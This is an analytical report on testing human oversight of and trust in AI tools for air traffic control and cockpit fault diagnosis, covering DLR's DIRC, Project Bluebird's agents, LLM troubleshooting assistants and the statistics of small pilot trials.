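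DLR began with extra support tools. In its simulations, a single controller using them handled up to 80% of the sector's declared capacity (the most traffic the sector normally accepts). But there were so many tools that they added workload, and DLR then designed a digital controller that takes over whole flights.

Hunger and Materne (2025), in *The Impact of Single Controller Operation vs. Dual-Operator Setups on Workload*, measured how working alone with support tools affects a controller's workload. Twelve controllers worked both alone and in a pair, at two traffic levels above 80% of capacity. Their workload ratings on the NASA-TLX and ISA did not differ significantly between the two arrangements, but they took significantly longer to answer the ISA prompts when alone. The slower responses may indicate strain that the ratings did not capture, as slower responses to a secondary task can.

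Hunger and Materne conclude that working alone has no critical effect on workload. To support this, they treat the change from two controllers to one as an increase in traffic per person, and report that workload rises by only 2–3% when they scale this to a 10% increase. But going from two controllers to one doubles the traffic per person. If they scaled down from that doubling, the whole change would raise workload by roughly 20–30%, and a trial with 12 controllers could easily miss a difference of that size.

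### How the digital controller shares the work

LOKI ran from April 2022 to March 2026. Its digital controller is called DIRC (Digital Interactive Reliable Controller). DLR collected controllers' requirements in a workshop and an online survey, then had the design checked against these requirements in further workshops (Bruder, Schulze Kissing and colleagues, 2024, *LOKI*). The partners included the German and Austrian air traffic control providers, the international federation of controllers' associations and EASA's AI group.

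*Synergies in the Skies* (2025), a DLR paper on the concept, places DIRC at EASA's Level 2B because the human and the machine share a goal and can redistribute the work between them. DLR assigns complete flights to DIRC, so the human still does every part of the job for the remaining aircraft. A human who left a single task, such as resolving conflicts, to DIRC for every aircraft in the sector would lose practice at that task, and might need too long to understand the traffic if DIRC failed.

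This doesn't remove the problem entirely. If DIRC happens to get all the awkward crossings, the human will rarely solve one. The DLR paper therefore advises against taking too many flights away from the human, even when DIRC could handle more.

In an interface test, DLR tried a simple division of flights by altitude. DIRC guided everything above flight level 365 (about 36,500 feet) and the human guided everything below. The participants liked having a clear boundary but found that it complicated emergencies. For example, an aircraft that loses cabin pressure descends quickly from DIRC's airspace into the human's. Participants also said they would rather handle complex situations themselves because they did not expect DIRC to solve them.

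DIRC has to hand a flight back to the controller when it reaches its limits. For a student thesis at DLR, *Vergleich verschiedener Degradierungsverfahren hoher Automatisierungsstufen in der Flugsicherung*, Diedrich (2026) asked experts to compare ways of doing this in three situations: a conflict, a partial system failure and a pilot's request for a new altitude. He recommends handing over both aircraft in a conflict at the same time, because a controller who receives only one can't freely choose which to turn. A countdown helped announce the handover. Letting DIRC and the controller share control of one aircraft had no advantage.

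These handovers cover only problems that DIRC detects. If it gives an unsafe instruction without detecting the danger, no countdown starts, and the human has to notice the error unprompted.

### The claim of 25% more traffic

DLR's main result, announced in June 2026, was that human and digital controllers together managed up to 25% more traffic in simulations than a sector's present maximum (DLR, *AI opens up new possibilities for air traffic control and the cockpit*, 2026). DLR's *AI-Driven Automation and Flexibility for Air Traffic Control* reports that European controllers took part and handled the traffic "safely and efficiently".

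Neither account gives the number of controllers, the length of the runs or the share of flights that DIRC guided. Neither reports scores for workload or trust, or how often the humans overruled DIRC. The simulations were probably the study with controllers that Bruder and colleagues had planned for autumn 2025, but DLR does not appear to have published a paper on them by early October 2026. "Up to 25%" could describe most of the runs or only the best one. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DLR studies human-AI collaboration for future flight operations* attributes the gain to a lower routine workload, which DLR's announcement does not report as a finding.

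The baseline is also hard to interpret. A sector's declared capacity is a planning limit, and controllers don't suddenly fail above it, so two humans might also have managed 110% or 125% of it for an hour in a simulator. To credit DIRC with the gain, DLR would need runs in which a human pair faced the same traffic, and it mentions none.

But if the claim holds and one controller and DIRC can reliably handle 125% of capacity, they could do so without the human ever looking at DIRC's flights. In a hypothetical sector with a declared capacity of 40 flights an hour, the team would handle 50. In the earlier simulations, a controller with support tools managed 80% of capacity alone, which would be 32 flights here. DIRC could take the other 18, leaving the human with no more flights than single controllers handled in those simulations.

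Böhm and colleagues describe overseeing DIRC's aircraft as part of the controller's job. A controller who neglects this is over-relying on DIRC, but as long as DIRC makes no mistakes, the neglect will if anything raise the capacity figure, because it leaves more time for the other 32 flights. A controller who checks every instruction might manage only 45 flights in total, and would then rank below the less careful one on traffic handled.

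*Synergies in the Skies* gives some reason to expect the neglect. It cites studies in which controllers detected certain conflicts only when they worked without automated support. With the support, they looked at the aircraft involved but did not analyse the situation further. An eye tracker would have recorded them as monitoring the traffic, so DLR would need to test what controllers understood as well as where they looked.

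The interface test gives a rough idea of how much attention dealing with DIRC takes. Böhm and colleagues tested two designs with four controllers and six other air traffic experts. One resembled the flight strips on which controllers traditionally record each aircraft's instructions, and the other was a separate small display with its own picture of the traffic. They had dropped a third, speech-based design after experts in an earlier workshop said the sound would disturb controllers' concentration. Participants looked at a still image of the traffic, heard a tone, dealt with a request from DIRC and then looked back at the image, in which something had changed.

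| | Flight strips | Separate display |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating (0 to 10) | 5.5 | 6.6 |
| Glances back and forth between displays | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| Time to deal with the request | 19.6 seconds | 18.9 seconds |
| Changes noticed | 67% | 63% |

Participants missed about a third of the changes with either design. The difference between the designs is far too small to matter, since the percentages would fit 18 of 27 and 15 of 24 changes spotted. The miss rate doesn't apply to real work, because some changes were harder to spot than others and comparing two still images differs from watching moving traffic. Participants preferred the separate display, but that doesn't show whether they kept track of the traffic while using it.

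DLR concludes from LOKI that performance alone does not create trust, and that operators also need training, a gradual introduction to the system and clear information about what it can and can't do. This advice is plausible, but it would be more useful to know whether controllers with that information caught more of DIRC's errors.

### An examination for trainee controllers, taken by software

NATS works with the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute on Project Bluebird, which develops agents that can control aircraft. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, argue that academic research has simplified air traffic control so much that a good result reveals little about the real job. They therefore tested two agents against the course NATS gives new trainees.

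The course lasts five months and follows requirements set by the UK's Civil Aviation Authority. Trainees control traffic in about 30 practice exercises in an invented sector called Medway, then take exercises they have not seen before. The project recreated these exercises in its own simulator. It also worked out which of the course's objectives a machine could reasonably be expected to meet, through 15 workshops with controllers and instructors over a year.

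Instructors normally grade six competencies: safety, controlling, planning, coordination, communication and human factors. The project left out the last two. An agent sends its instructions through software, so it doesn't need to speak clearly on the radio. "Human factors" in this course means things like a trainee's attitude and resilience after a mistake. The agents also had some help, because agreements with neighbouring sectors were fixed in advance and the simulator updated the flight strips automatically.

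For the examination, each agent controlled traffic in three 30-minute exercises while an instructor watched. The instructor graded each competency on a four-point scale, from "not achieved" to "fully achieved", and wrote a report explaining the grades. A certified assessor then read all three reports and judged each competency satisfactory or unsatisfactory. A candidate has to be satisfactory in every competency to pass, but there is no fixed pass mark.

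One agent, Hawk, follows rules that its developers drew up from interviews with experts and from training materials. The other, Falcon, searches for efficient routes that keep aircraft apart and bring them to the right exit. Neither passed. The table shows where each agent met the assessor's standard:

| Agent and date | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | No | No | No | Yes |
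| Hawk, January 2025 | No | No | No | No |
| Hawk, August 2025 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The written reports helped Hawk's developers improve it. In the first round, Hawk failed three times to get an aircraft to the altitude agreed with the next sector, and its plans seemed short-term. The developers changed it to detect conflicts earlier and move aircraft into position ahead of time. In August, every aircraft left the sector at the agreed altitude.

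Some of that improvement may be specific to the exercises. Carvell and colleagues describe only three examination exercises, so Hawk was probably tested on the same ones again after its developers had read detailed comments on its first attempt. Testing it on new exercises would show how much of the improvement carries over to other traffic.

### Why the agents failed on safety

Neither agent let two aircraft come too close in the results Carvell and colleagues describe. Both agents still failed on safety because the course teaches controllers to *ensure* separation, meaning aircraft will stay apart even if the controller gives no further instructions.

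When one aircraft is climbing and another is crossing above it, a controller could clear the first all the way to its cruising altitude, having calculated that it will pass well behind the second. That calculation may be wrong if the wind changes or the pilot reacts slowly. The course teaches trainees to clear the climbing aircraft only to 1,000 feet below the other, then let it continue once the two aircraft have passed. If the radio fails before then, the climbing aircraft levels off safely. An assessor found six cases in which Hawk had failed to ensure separation, and one unsafe instruction.

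Both agents would have scored perfectly on a count of collisions or near misses, which is a good argument for using human examiners. Good outcomes can also lead controllers to trust an agent more than they should. A controller who supervised Hawk for a week might come to trust it after seeing hundreds of aircraft pass at safe distances, although an instructor would have failed it for how it kept them apart.

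The examiners were fairly consistent. In a separate test, at least seven instructors graded each of 19 half-hour runs, some by human trainees and some by agents. Their agreement was 0.64 on one measure and 0.59 on another, where 1 is perfect. That is well above chance, but two instructors could still grade the same run differently, which is one reason to have an assessor weigh several reports. The instructors agreed about as well on the agents' runs as on the trainees'.

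The examination measured the agents' competence. No controller shared the traffic with Hawk, depended on it or had to decide whether to overrule it. The instructors who graded it had time to study each instruction and no aircraft of their own to guide, so even a low grade doesn't show that a busy controller would have spotted the same fault.

The grades still measure Hawk's reliability, which is half of what a study of trust needs. Trust is calibrated when it matches reliability, and researchers in most of the trials described so far knew only roughly how reliable the tool was. The August results suggest that a controller should trust Hawk to meet agreed altitudes but watch how it keeps aircraft apart, at least in traffic like Medway's. Researchers could ask controllers who had worked with Hawk where they expect it to go wrong, then compare the answers with the assessor's reports.

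### How controllers handle the tools they already have

In *Trustworthy AI*, Procter and Rouncefield (2025) started with the software in use today, such as tools that warn of possible conflicts. They used ethnography, watching people do their normal work and asking them about it. They observed controllers in two UK operations rooms and trainees in simulators. They also recorded discussions, averaging about an hour, with 12 controllers and with instructors at a training college.

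The controllers did not regard their tools as fully reliable. One said that a conflict tool could overload controllers with warnings when they wanted to climb an aircraft, that at least half of the warnings were not about real conflicts, and that the skill lay in "weeding out the spurious conflict alerts". Another considered 90% of what a tool did "spot on", but had learned to be careful in situations where they had been caught out before.

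Procter and Rouncefield describe this as knowing a tool's "trust contours", the regions where it deserves more or less trust. They conclude that a tool can be useful without being perfect, provided controllers can recognise when it is likely to be wrong and know what to do instead. Controllers in SATI's trials had demanded at least 99.95% reliability, but these controllers work every day with tools they describe as less reliable than that.

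Procter and Rouncefield's follow-up, *Trust & Air Traffic Control* (2026), identifies several ways in which controllers check a tool. Controllers remember the unusual cases in which it has misled them or a colleague, and they know roughly how it works. When in doubt, they compare it with their other tools. They are also trained never to base a decision on a tool alone.

Controllers learn much of this from one another. They work in "watches", groups that share the same shifts, and pick up tips by seeing how others use a tool. Different watches use the same tools somewhat differently. Controllers also adjust their trust in one another. They take more shortcuts and leave more unsaid with an experienced colleague whose style they know, and work more formally with someone newly qualified. A digital controller that adapted its style to the person next to it might therefore be easier to work with,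 but its behaviour would be harder to learn.

The second article appears to draw on the same fieldwork as the first, so it adds detail but not independent confirmation. As in HAIKU's debriefings, controllers can describe only the errors they noticed. Suppose a controller receives 50 real warnings and 50 false ones, and dismisses 48 of the false ones but also 2 of the real ones. If another safeguard resolves those two conflicts, the controller may remember only having become good at ignoring false warnings.

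British air traffic control is very safe partly because separation rules, colleagues, onboard collision warnings and pilots all help to prevent an error from becoming an accident. Its safety therefore doesn't prove that each controller's trust is well calibrated. LOKI's concept would remove one of these safeguards, the second controller on the sector.

Procter and Rouncefield see two likely ways for controllers to work with agents. In one, the controller keeps control and the agent recommends actions. In the other, the agent runs the sector and the controller supervises, which could weaken the skills the controller needs to spot the agent's mistakes. UK controllers have to control traffic for at least 14 hours a month to stay qualified, and a regulator would have to decide whether hours spent supervising an agent count.

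### One failure seen by three methods

An examination can reveal whether an agent makes the mistake of clearing a climbing aircraft through another's altitude because it predicts that the two will miss each other. With enough exercises, it can also reveal how often this happens. In the tests by Carvell and colleagues, the examiners criticised how Hawk kept aircraft apart even though none came too close. The tests could not show whether a controller working beside Hawk would step in.

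Fieldwork could show whether controllers had learned to look out for the mistake and whether they had warned each other about it. It would also reveal habits that experimenters might not think to test, such as comparing the agent's plan with a second tool. But researchers can observe these habits only after people have used the agent for a while, and controllers should not learn about an unsafe climb by experience with real passengers.

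A simulation can safely test whether a controller catches an unsafe climb. In a hypothetical trial, 12 controllers each work with a digital controller twice, once at 100% of capacity and once at 125%. In each run, the researchers have the digital controller clear one aircraft to climb through the altitude of another that the human is guiding. They count how many of the humans intervene before the aircraft come within five miles of each other. If 10 of the 12 intervene at 100% but only 5 at 125%, the extra traffic weakens oversight. Without the planted error, the two traffic levels would have looked equally safe.

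Controllers in that trial would have only a few hours with the agent, far less time than those in Procter and Rouncefield's study had to learn their tools' weaknesses. The researchers could partly make up for this by giving half of the controllers the examiners' reports beforehand. If that half caught more of the unsafe climbs than the other half, the result would support LOKI's advice to tell operators about an AI's limits.

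Such knowledge can also go out of date. A controller who had learned to check the January version of Hawk for missed exit altitudes would have been looking for the wrong fault by August. Because Hawk changed this much in seven months, the examination and the simulation would both need to be repeated after a major update, and controllers would need to know which weaknesses had gone and which were new.

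## Fault-diagnosis assistants: the Stanford flight trial and Lufthansa's project

Most of the tools tested so far give advice in a fixed form, such as a list of three airports or a new heading, so experimenters can decide in advance which advice is right. An assistant that helps diagnose a fault may instead answer in full sentences and word them differently each time. Stanford University and the US Air Force Test Pilot School tested one such assistant in a business jet, and Lufthansa Group investigated another with EASA. Neither appears to have published results as of early October 2026.

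### A search tool that writes its own answers

When a warning light comes on, a pilot normally searches checklists and manuals to find out what it means and what to do. Stanford's iPad assistant does that search in seconds. Beach (2026), in *Stanford researchers and Air Force partner to test AI copilots*, compares it to an advanced "Ctrl + F", the keyboard shortcut for finding a word in a document. The assistant also takes a further step that matters for testing. It uses retrieval-augmented generation, which means it finds relevant passages and then writes a new answer based on them, whereas Ctrl + F shows the manual's own words.

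Beach doesn't mention a language model, the kind of AI that produces text. But two members of the team, Marc Schlichting and Mykel Kochenderfer, explained the technique in an earlier paper, *LeRAAT* (Schlichting, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2025). Such systems, they write, generally use one language model to find the passages and another to turn them into an answer, so the iPad assistant almost certainly contains a language model. It may be a later version of LeRAAT, the prototype in that paper, but neither source links the two.

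LeRAAT works with an Airbus A320 in a flight simulation program. Its software cuts the aircraft's manuals into short, overlapping pieces and converts each piece into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a warning appears or the pilot asks a question, the software looks for the ten pieces closest in meaning. It sends them to OpenAI's GPT-4o, along with the aircraft's warning messages, its speed, altitude and other flight data, the weather and the nearby runways. GPT-4o then writes a short answer, and the pilot can ask follow-up questions.

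Searching the manuals first makes hallucinations, or invented answers, less likely but doesn't rule them out. If the search misses a page containing an exception to a procedure, the model may write an answer that looks complete but omits the exception. Beach reports that the Stanford team worked extensively on hallucinations but gives no error rate.

Three professional pilots tried LeRAAT in two scenarios, a suspected fuel leak and the failure of two hydraulic pumps on final approach. They liked its suggestions for where to divert, but wanted to speak to it instead of typing and wanted it to take account of official notices to pilots, which can announce runway closures. Schlichting and colleagues noticed that pilots who followed the assistant's instructions resolved the situation faster than those who did not. Three pilots are too few to support a general conclusion, and speed doesn't show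 whether the advice was good.

### Twenty-four pilots in a Learjet

For the flight trial, 24 pilots from the Test Pilot School flew a Learjet 25 through two scenarios, "once without the AI assistant and once with it", as Beach puts it. The team wanted to know how the assistant affected the pilots' workload, decisions and ability to diagnose failures that are hard to interpret. In January 2026 the researchers were still analysing the data and planned to publish a paper.

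From Beach's description, each pilot may have flown both scenarios twice, or one with the assistant and the other without it. Repeating a scenario, as in the JARVIS trial, is a particular problem for fault diagnosis, because a pilot who has already traced a warning to a failed pump doesn't need an assistant to find it again.

The trial was also a student project. Students at the school design a flight test and its safety plan as part of their final work, and at least one member of the test team, Captain Jorge Cervantes, was a student. FlightGlobal describes the 24 participants as test pilot students too. Some may have known the people running the trial and wanted their project to succeed, which could have raised their ratings of the assistant. This would affect the flight recordings less than the questionnaires.

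Cervantes said the flights helped him understand which information pilots trusted and what follow-up questions they asked under pressure. If the team saved the assistant's answers, experts could still grade each one and compare the grade with what the pilot did next. This comparison would show more about trust than an average rating, provided the assistant made some mistakes.

### What real flight adds and what it forbids

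Stanford's simulator already moves in every direction, and its controls vibrate and resist the pilot's hands. A real aircraft adds sunlight on the tablet, engine noise, other traffic and turbulence throughout the flight. Turbulence shakes the tablet and makes typing harder. Noise will matter more for the team's newer version, which talks to pilots, because it may mishear a question and answer the wrong one. If the language model runs on a distant computer, the flight also tests the data connection.

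In a flight trial, a pilot who reads the screen for too long can actually drift off altitude, but the fault is usually staged because disabling a system such as the hydraulics would be unsafe. The pilot knows that the aircraft is healthy and that a second pilot will probably step in before a mistake becomes dangerous. A flight trial can therefore show fairly well whether pilots can use the assistant while flying, but it shows less about how they diagnose a fault when they are afraid.

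Wrong advice is the hardest thing to test in the air. If the assistant recommends shutting down the healthy engine, a pilot in a simulator can do it and see what happens, but a crew in flight can't allow that. They can ask the pilot to announce each action and wait for the safety pilot's approval, so that researchers can still record the decision. But the wait also gives the pilot extra time to think, so pilots may catch more errors than they would without the approval step.

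The Stanford team used the simulator for rare and cascading failures that are too dangerous to test in flight. It could also have run one of the flight scenarios in the simulator. If pilots asked similar questions and made similar decisions in both settings, that would be a reason to believe the simulator results for the dangerous failures too. Beach mentions no such comparison and doesn't give the number of pilots or any results for the simulator sessions.

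### Test pilots and airline pilots

Test pilots are trained to look for faults in unfamiliar equipment, and students at this school also learn to test AI. Stanford Engineering's *Stanford engineers help prepare Air Force test pilots* describes a two-week course on the subject. The U.S. Air Force's *A New Era in Testing* dates the first course to January 2025 and mentions exercises in which students develop and test AI agents for combat. Pilots with this training probably question an assistant more than an airline pilot would after a hundred uneventful flights with it. Airline pilots might therefore miss wrong advice that test pilots catch, and it would be a serious warning if even test pilots followed it.

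The trial could overstate or understate how much the assistant would help airline pilots. A tool that searches the manual helps most when the pilot doesn't know what is in it. A test pilot student may have only a few hours in a Learjet, whereas an airline pilot flies one type of aircraft for years and knows its common failures, so airline pilots may benefit less. But test pilots are used to flying, reading and reasoning about an unfamiliar problem at the same time, and may need less help. Airline crews also divide the work, with one pilot flying while the other reads the checklist.

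Schlichting and colleagues expected language models to help most in general aviation, which includes private flying, because its pilots typically have less training than airline crews. Test pilots, who are much more highly trained, are a sensible choice for the first flights of an experimental tool because they can handle surprises and describe them precisely. But a developer who wanted to sell the tool to private pilots would have to test it with private pilots.

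### What is known about Lufthansa's assistant

EASA uses Innovation Partnership Contracts to explore real applications of new technology with companies before there are rules for them. Under one of these contracts, Lufthansa Group investigated a troubleshooting assistant based on a large language model. Martin Ricklin, Marcel Bauer and Urszula Szamotulska presented the work in an hour-long session at EASA's AI conference in August 2025, according to the agenda (EASA, 2025).

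EASA's written account of the conference names the project but not the assistant's users, the tests or the results. Lufthansa has several tools that would fit the description:

| Tool | User | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Future Quick Reference Handbook | Pilots | Answers spoken or typed questions using a GPT model and data from the airline group and the aircraft's manufacturer |
| AI Maintenance Assistant | Maintenance technicians | Supports maintenance and troubleshooting |
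| TechOps co-pilot | Maintenance engineers | Suggests how to trace a fault, answers follow-up questions and passes difficult cases to a specialist |

The first comes from Lufthansa Group's own list of AI projects and the second from Lufthansa Industry Solutions' *High legal certainty when using AI in maintenance*. The software company Nagarro built the third for a client it describes as Germany's largest airline. No public source links any of them to the EASA project. "Troubleshooting" in aviation usually means finding a fault on the ground so that it can be repaired. Maintenance staff are therefore the more likely users, though this inference rests on one word.

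Nagarro claims that its tool cut troubleshooting from hours to minutes, but describes no test. It also lists "80%" beside "answer reliability" without explaining how it measured that figure. If one answer in five were wrong, an engineer would have to check every answer, which could use up much of the time saved.

A trial with maintenance engineers would differ from one with pilots because an engineer has time to check the manual, and the first effects of a wrong answer may be an unnecessary part replacement and a delayed flight. If the repair seems to work, engineers might discover the mistake only when the fault returns. Past repairs are a good source of test cases because the records show which repair finally fixed each fault. The team would have to remove those records from the documents the assistant searches, or it would be testing whether the assistant can look up the answer.

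### Answers that change from run to run

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Large Language Models on Aviation Operational Knowledge* introduces Pre-Flight, a multiple-choice test of what language models know about aviation operations. The test is meant to help separate real understanding from answers that only sound plausible. Multiple choice makes grading easy, but a pilot who asks an assistant about a failed generator gets a written answer, and a model that would pick the right option on the test may still leave a step out of that answer.

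*AeroCopilotBench* (2026) tests AI agents on emergency procedures in a simulated cockpit and compares their actions with the handbook for that aircraft. It reports that agents omit steps across repeated runs and act on general knowledge when the aircraft requires something different. The second error is hard for a pilot to notice because advice that is correct for most aircraft sounds familiar.

Variation between runs can ruin a trial that relies on the assistant's natural errors. Suppose an assistant omits an important step in 10% of its answers. If 24 pilots each receive one answer, about two or three will get a faulty one, and there is an 8% chance that nobody will. Those who do may see different faults, some obvious and some subtle. Developers can set a model to vary its wording less, but pilots will still phrase their questions differently and get different answers.

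An answer's wording is poor evidence of its quality, because a language model can give a clear, confident reason for the wrong action. Asking the model to explain itself may therefore make a bad answer more convincing. This is a problem for EASA's objective EXP-12, which requires an explanation that lets the operator judge the output. Showing the original manual page beside the answer would help more, as long as the page includes the exceptions.

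### Grading a paragraph

Someone has to judge whether each answer was right, and software can do only part of this. *An Intelligent Fault Diagnosis Method for General Aviation Aircraft* (2026) describes a system in which one AI model identifies an engine fault from sensor data and a language model then writes a report about it. The reports were scored automatically. When the language model also received a structured list of how engine parts fail and the effects of each failure, the reports covered 71% of the expected chains of cause and effect, compared with 34% without the list. The hallucination rate fell by about a fifth, and most of the remaining hallucinations involved sensors that the analysis had not flagged.

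The reports' conclusions also scored above 0.94 out of 1 for consistency. But the score measured whether the text agreed with the first model's diagnosis, so a report that explained a wrong diagnosis would score well. Automated scores can help a team sort through thousands of answers, but a trial needs experts who know the aircraft to judge the answers that operators actually saw.

Two experts should grade each answer separately, without knowing what the pilot did, against a list of required and forbidden actions written before the trial. If 24 pilots receive five answers each and an expert needs three minutes per answer, grading takes the two experts 12 hours in total, which is little work compared with running the flights.

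Many answers will be partly right. If an assistant lists six steps and one is dangerous, a pilot who carries out only the other five has neither accepted nor rejected the whole answer. The team should therefore record reliance separately for each step that affects safety.

### Planting an error in free text

The simplest solution is to prepare the assistant's responses in advance. Fraunhofer IKS's *Dependable LLM-Supported Troubleshooting* demonstrates a factory assistant using pre-generated responses to pre-defined scenarios. For a trial, the team would ask the real assistant the same question perhaps 50 times, have experts grade the answers, and choose an error it made. They would then prepare a correct version and a faulty version that match in length and tone and differ in only one fact.

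Suppose a generator fails on an invented business jet. The manual allows one attempt to restart it, but none if an overheat light is on, and in this scenario the light is on. The team could plant any of these errors:

| Error in the text | What the assistant writes | How the pilot could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing condition | Restart the generator once | The printed checklist mentions the overheat light |
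| Rule from another aircraft | Restart it up to twice, even with the light on | The printed checklist forbids it |
| Invented evidence | The temperature reading is normal, so restart it | The aircraft has no such reading, and the light is on |

In each case, the simulator records whether the pilot presses the restart switch, so nobody has to interpret what the pilot thought of the paragraph. The three errors may produce very different results, since a pilot can spot invented evidence by looking at the instruments but can notice a missing condition only by knowing it already or looking it up.

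Fixed text fails when the pilot asks an unexpected follow-up question. The team can prepare answers to the most likely questions and have a hidden researcher choose among them, but the conversation will still sound odd if the pilot asks something else. Turning off follow-up questions solves this problem but also removes one of the main ways pilots might discover the error.

Alternatively, the team can leave the assistant running and delete the sentence about the overheat light from its copy of the manual, while keeping that sentence in the pilot's printed checklist. The assistant then writes its own answers, and its follow-up answers will usually repeat the mistake. It may still mention the light, because its general knowledge covers overheating generators. The team therefore has to save every answer and count only the runs in which the pilot received the faulty answer. The team loses some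 runs this way, but it can see whether pilots question the assistant until it contradicts itself or simply open the checklist.

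## What a small trial can show about trust, and what it cannot

A trial with 20 pilots can't lose many runs and still be useful. In the diversion-adviser example, each pilot receives only one wrong recommendation, so the company has just 20 decisions from which to judge over-reliance. Two pilots accepted the wrong airport, or 10%, which was the most the company had allowed.

### Two acceptances among 20 pilots

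The company wants to know about all the pilots who might use the adviser, and these 20 are only a sample. Another 20 might have included four who followed the wrong advice, or none. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. For a count like this one, the ends of the range can be calculated exactly. The lower end is the rate at which two or more acceptances would happen only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which two or fewer would be that rare.

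If an AI adviser misleads 2 of the 20 pilots in a trial, the 95% confidence interval for the share of pilots it would mislead runs from 1.2% to 31.7%, or from about one pilot in 80 to almost one in three.

A perfect score would leave less doubt, but still a lot. If a share p of all pilots would follow the wrong advice, the chance that none of 20 does so is (1 − p)²⁰. This chance falls to 5% when p is 13.9%, so after a perfect score the company could claim, with 95% confidence, only that the true rate is below about 14%. (A handy approximation is 3 divided by the number of pilots, which gives 15% here.)

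To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of pilots would follow the wrong advice, the company would need 299 independent encounters with a wrong recommendation and no acceptances. If 1% of pilots did follow it, the chance of seeing no acceptances in 299 encounters would be 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. With one acceptance, the company would need 473 encounters.

The same arithmetic shows how well the company's pass mark works, and what would happen if it allowed no acceptances at all:

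| Share of all pilots who would follow the wrong advice | Chance of passing if 2 acceptances are allowed | Chance of passing if none is allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.9% | 82% |
| 5% | 92% | 36% |
| 10% | 68% | 12% |
| 20% | 21% | 1% |
| 30% | 4% | Under 0.1% |

The trial would reject most of the very bad advisers. But if the company's limit is 10%, an adviser that misleads 20% of pilots would still pass about one time in five. The stricter mark would let few of these advisers pass, but it would also reject almost two-thirds of those that mislead only 5% of pilots. With 20 pilots, no pass mark can reliably reject the bad advisers without also rejecting many acceptable ones.

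### How large a difference 20 pilots can reveal

Workload ratings contain more information than yes-or-no decisions, and the company can compare each pilot's ratings with and without the adviser. The statistical power of this comparison is the chance of finding a significant difference when a real one of a given size exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. For paired ratings, the smallest difference they can detect with that power, in standard deviations, is roughly 2.8 divided by the square root of the number of pilots, or 0.63 for 20 pilots. An exact calculation gives 0.66, because it allows for the standard deviation being estimated from the same 20 people.

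The standard deviation here describes how much the pilots' *differences* vary, and converting it into NASA-TLX points takes an assumption. If the differences have a standard deviation of 15 points, the smallest detectable effects are:

| Pilots | In standard deviations | In NASA-TLX points |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.7 | 25 |
| 7 | 1.3 | 19 |
| 12 | 0.89 | 13 |
| 20 | 0.66 | 10 |
| 40 | 0.45 | 7 |

With a standard deviation of 20 points, a trial of 20 pilots could detect only differences of 13 points or more. Detecting a difference half that size would take about four times as many pilots.

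If the adviser lowers the average workload rating by 4 points in a trial with 20 pilots and a standard deviation of 15, the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 11 points to an increase of 3. The company can't claim from this result that the adviser reduces workload or that it makes no difference.

If the true benefit is 4 points, only about one such trial in five would find a significant effect. The observed reduction would have to be at least about 7 points to count as significant, so the trials that found an effect would exaggerate the benefit. If journals and project websites mainly report those trials, readers will overestimate the benefit even though every reported number is accurate.

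A company that wants to show its tool does not add workload should decide beforehand how large an increase would matter. If the threshold is 5 points, the whole interval has to lie below an increase of 5. In the example it does, so the company could say that any increase is probably smaller than 5 points.

Totals alone aren't enough to judge whether an assistant affected pilots' decisions. In the invented test of SafeTEAM's assistant, 15 of 20 pilots went around without it, and 9 of the same 20 went around when it was on but silent. Only the pilots who changed their decision provide evidence of a difference between the two conditions. If six pilots went around only without the assistant and none only with it, chance would produce a split that one-sided about 3% of the time. But the same totals could come from eight pilots who went around only without it and two who went around only with it,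 and chance would produce a split at least that uneven 11% of the time. A trial team should therefore publish each pilot's pair of decisions, which takes only a small table.

### Why 15 runs by one pilot are not 15 pilots

Giving each of the 20 pilots 15 wrong recommendations would produce 300 encounters, but the formula that requires 299 assumes the encounters are independent, and responses from the same pilot may not be. Even if no pilot accepts any of the recommendations, the trial may not show that the rate is below 1%.

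The formula assumes that each encounter is independent, but a pilot's habits carry over from one encounter to the next. If 90% of pilots always open the latest weather report and reject the trap airport, while 10% never open it and always accept, the true acceptance rate is 10%. Yet the chance that a group of 20 includes no pilots who always accept is 0.9²⁰, or 12%. In those cases the trial would record 300 correct rejections out of 300, and adding more runs per pilot would not reveal any acceptances.

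Real pilots are less extreme, and statisticians describe how far they go in this direction with a correlation, ρ. At 0, one decision by a pilot tells you nothing about that pilot's next one. At 1, the pilot always does the same thing. The number of independent observations that the runs are worth is approximately:

Effective number = total runs ÷ (1 + (runs per pilot − 1) × ρ)

If 20 pilots each complete 15 runs, and the correlation between runs by the same pilot (ρ) is 0.5, the 300 runs provide about as much information as 38 independent runs. Even with no errors in any run, the upper limit on the error rate would then be about 8%. With a ρ of only 0.1, the 300 runs would still be equivalent to just 125 independent runs.

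The same problem affects the results for correct advice. Pilots rejected 6 of 60 correct recommendations in the example. Six pilots may have rejected one each, or two pilots may have rejected all three they received. The first pattern suggests occasional doubts about the adviser, and the second suggests that two people don't want to use it. Neither the 10% rejection rate nor d′ distinguishes between the two patterns.

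Repeated runs are still worth flying because they show how consistent each pilot is and make each pilot's average more precise. But they can't show how much pilots differ from one another, which is usually the larger unknown.

### The complacency experiments

Even a trial with enough pilots could give the wrong answer if it ended too soon or gave the pilots too little to do. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people use a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. The participants had to steer by hand, manage the fuel, and catch any malfunctions that an automated monitoring routine missed. For some people the routine's reliability stayed either low or high, and for others it switched between the two every ten minutes.

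After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people whose routine varied in reliability. When monitoring was their only task, people noticed failures very well, and the routine's reliability made no difference.

Both results matter for the diversion adviser. Its pilots receive only four recommendations, each in a new emergency, so they hardly have time to form a habit. One of the four is wrong, which makes the adviser seem inconsistent. And if the researcher in the second seat handles the radio and the checklists, the pilot has little to do except judge the advice. Each of these conditions probably makes pilots more alert than they would be in service.

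The experiment is limited because it used a simple simulation and compared different patterns of automation with one another. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, left it out of their review for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) because it had no sufficiently comparable condition without automation. It therefore can't establish that people would have done better with no automated help.

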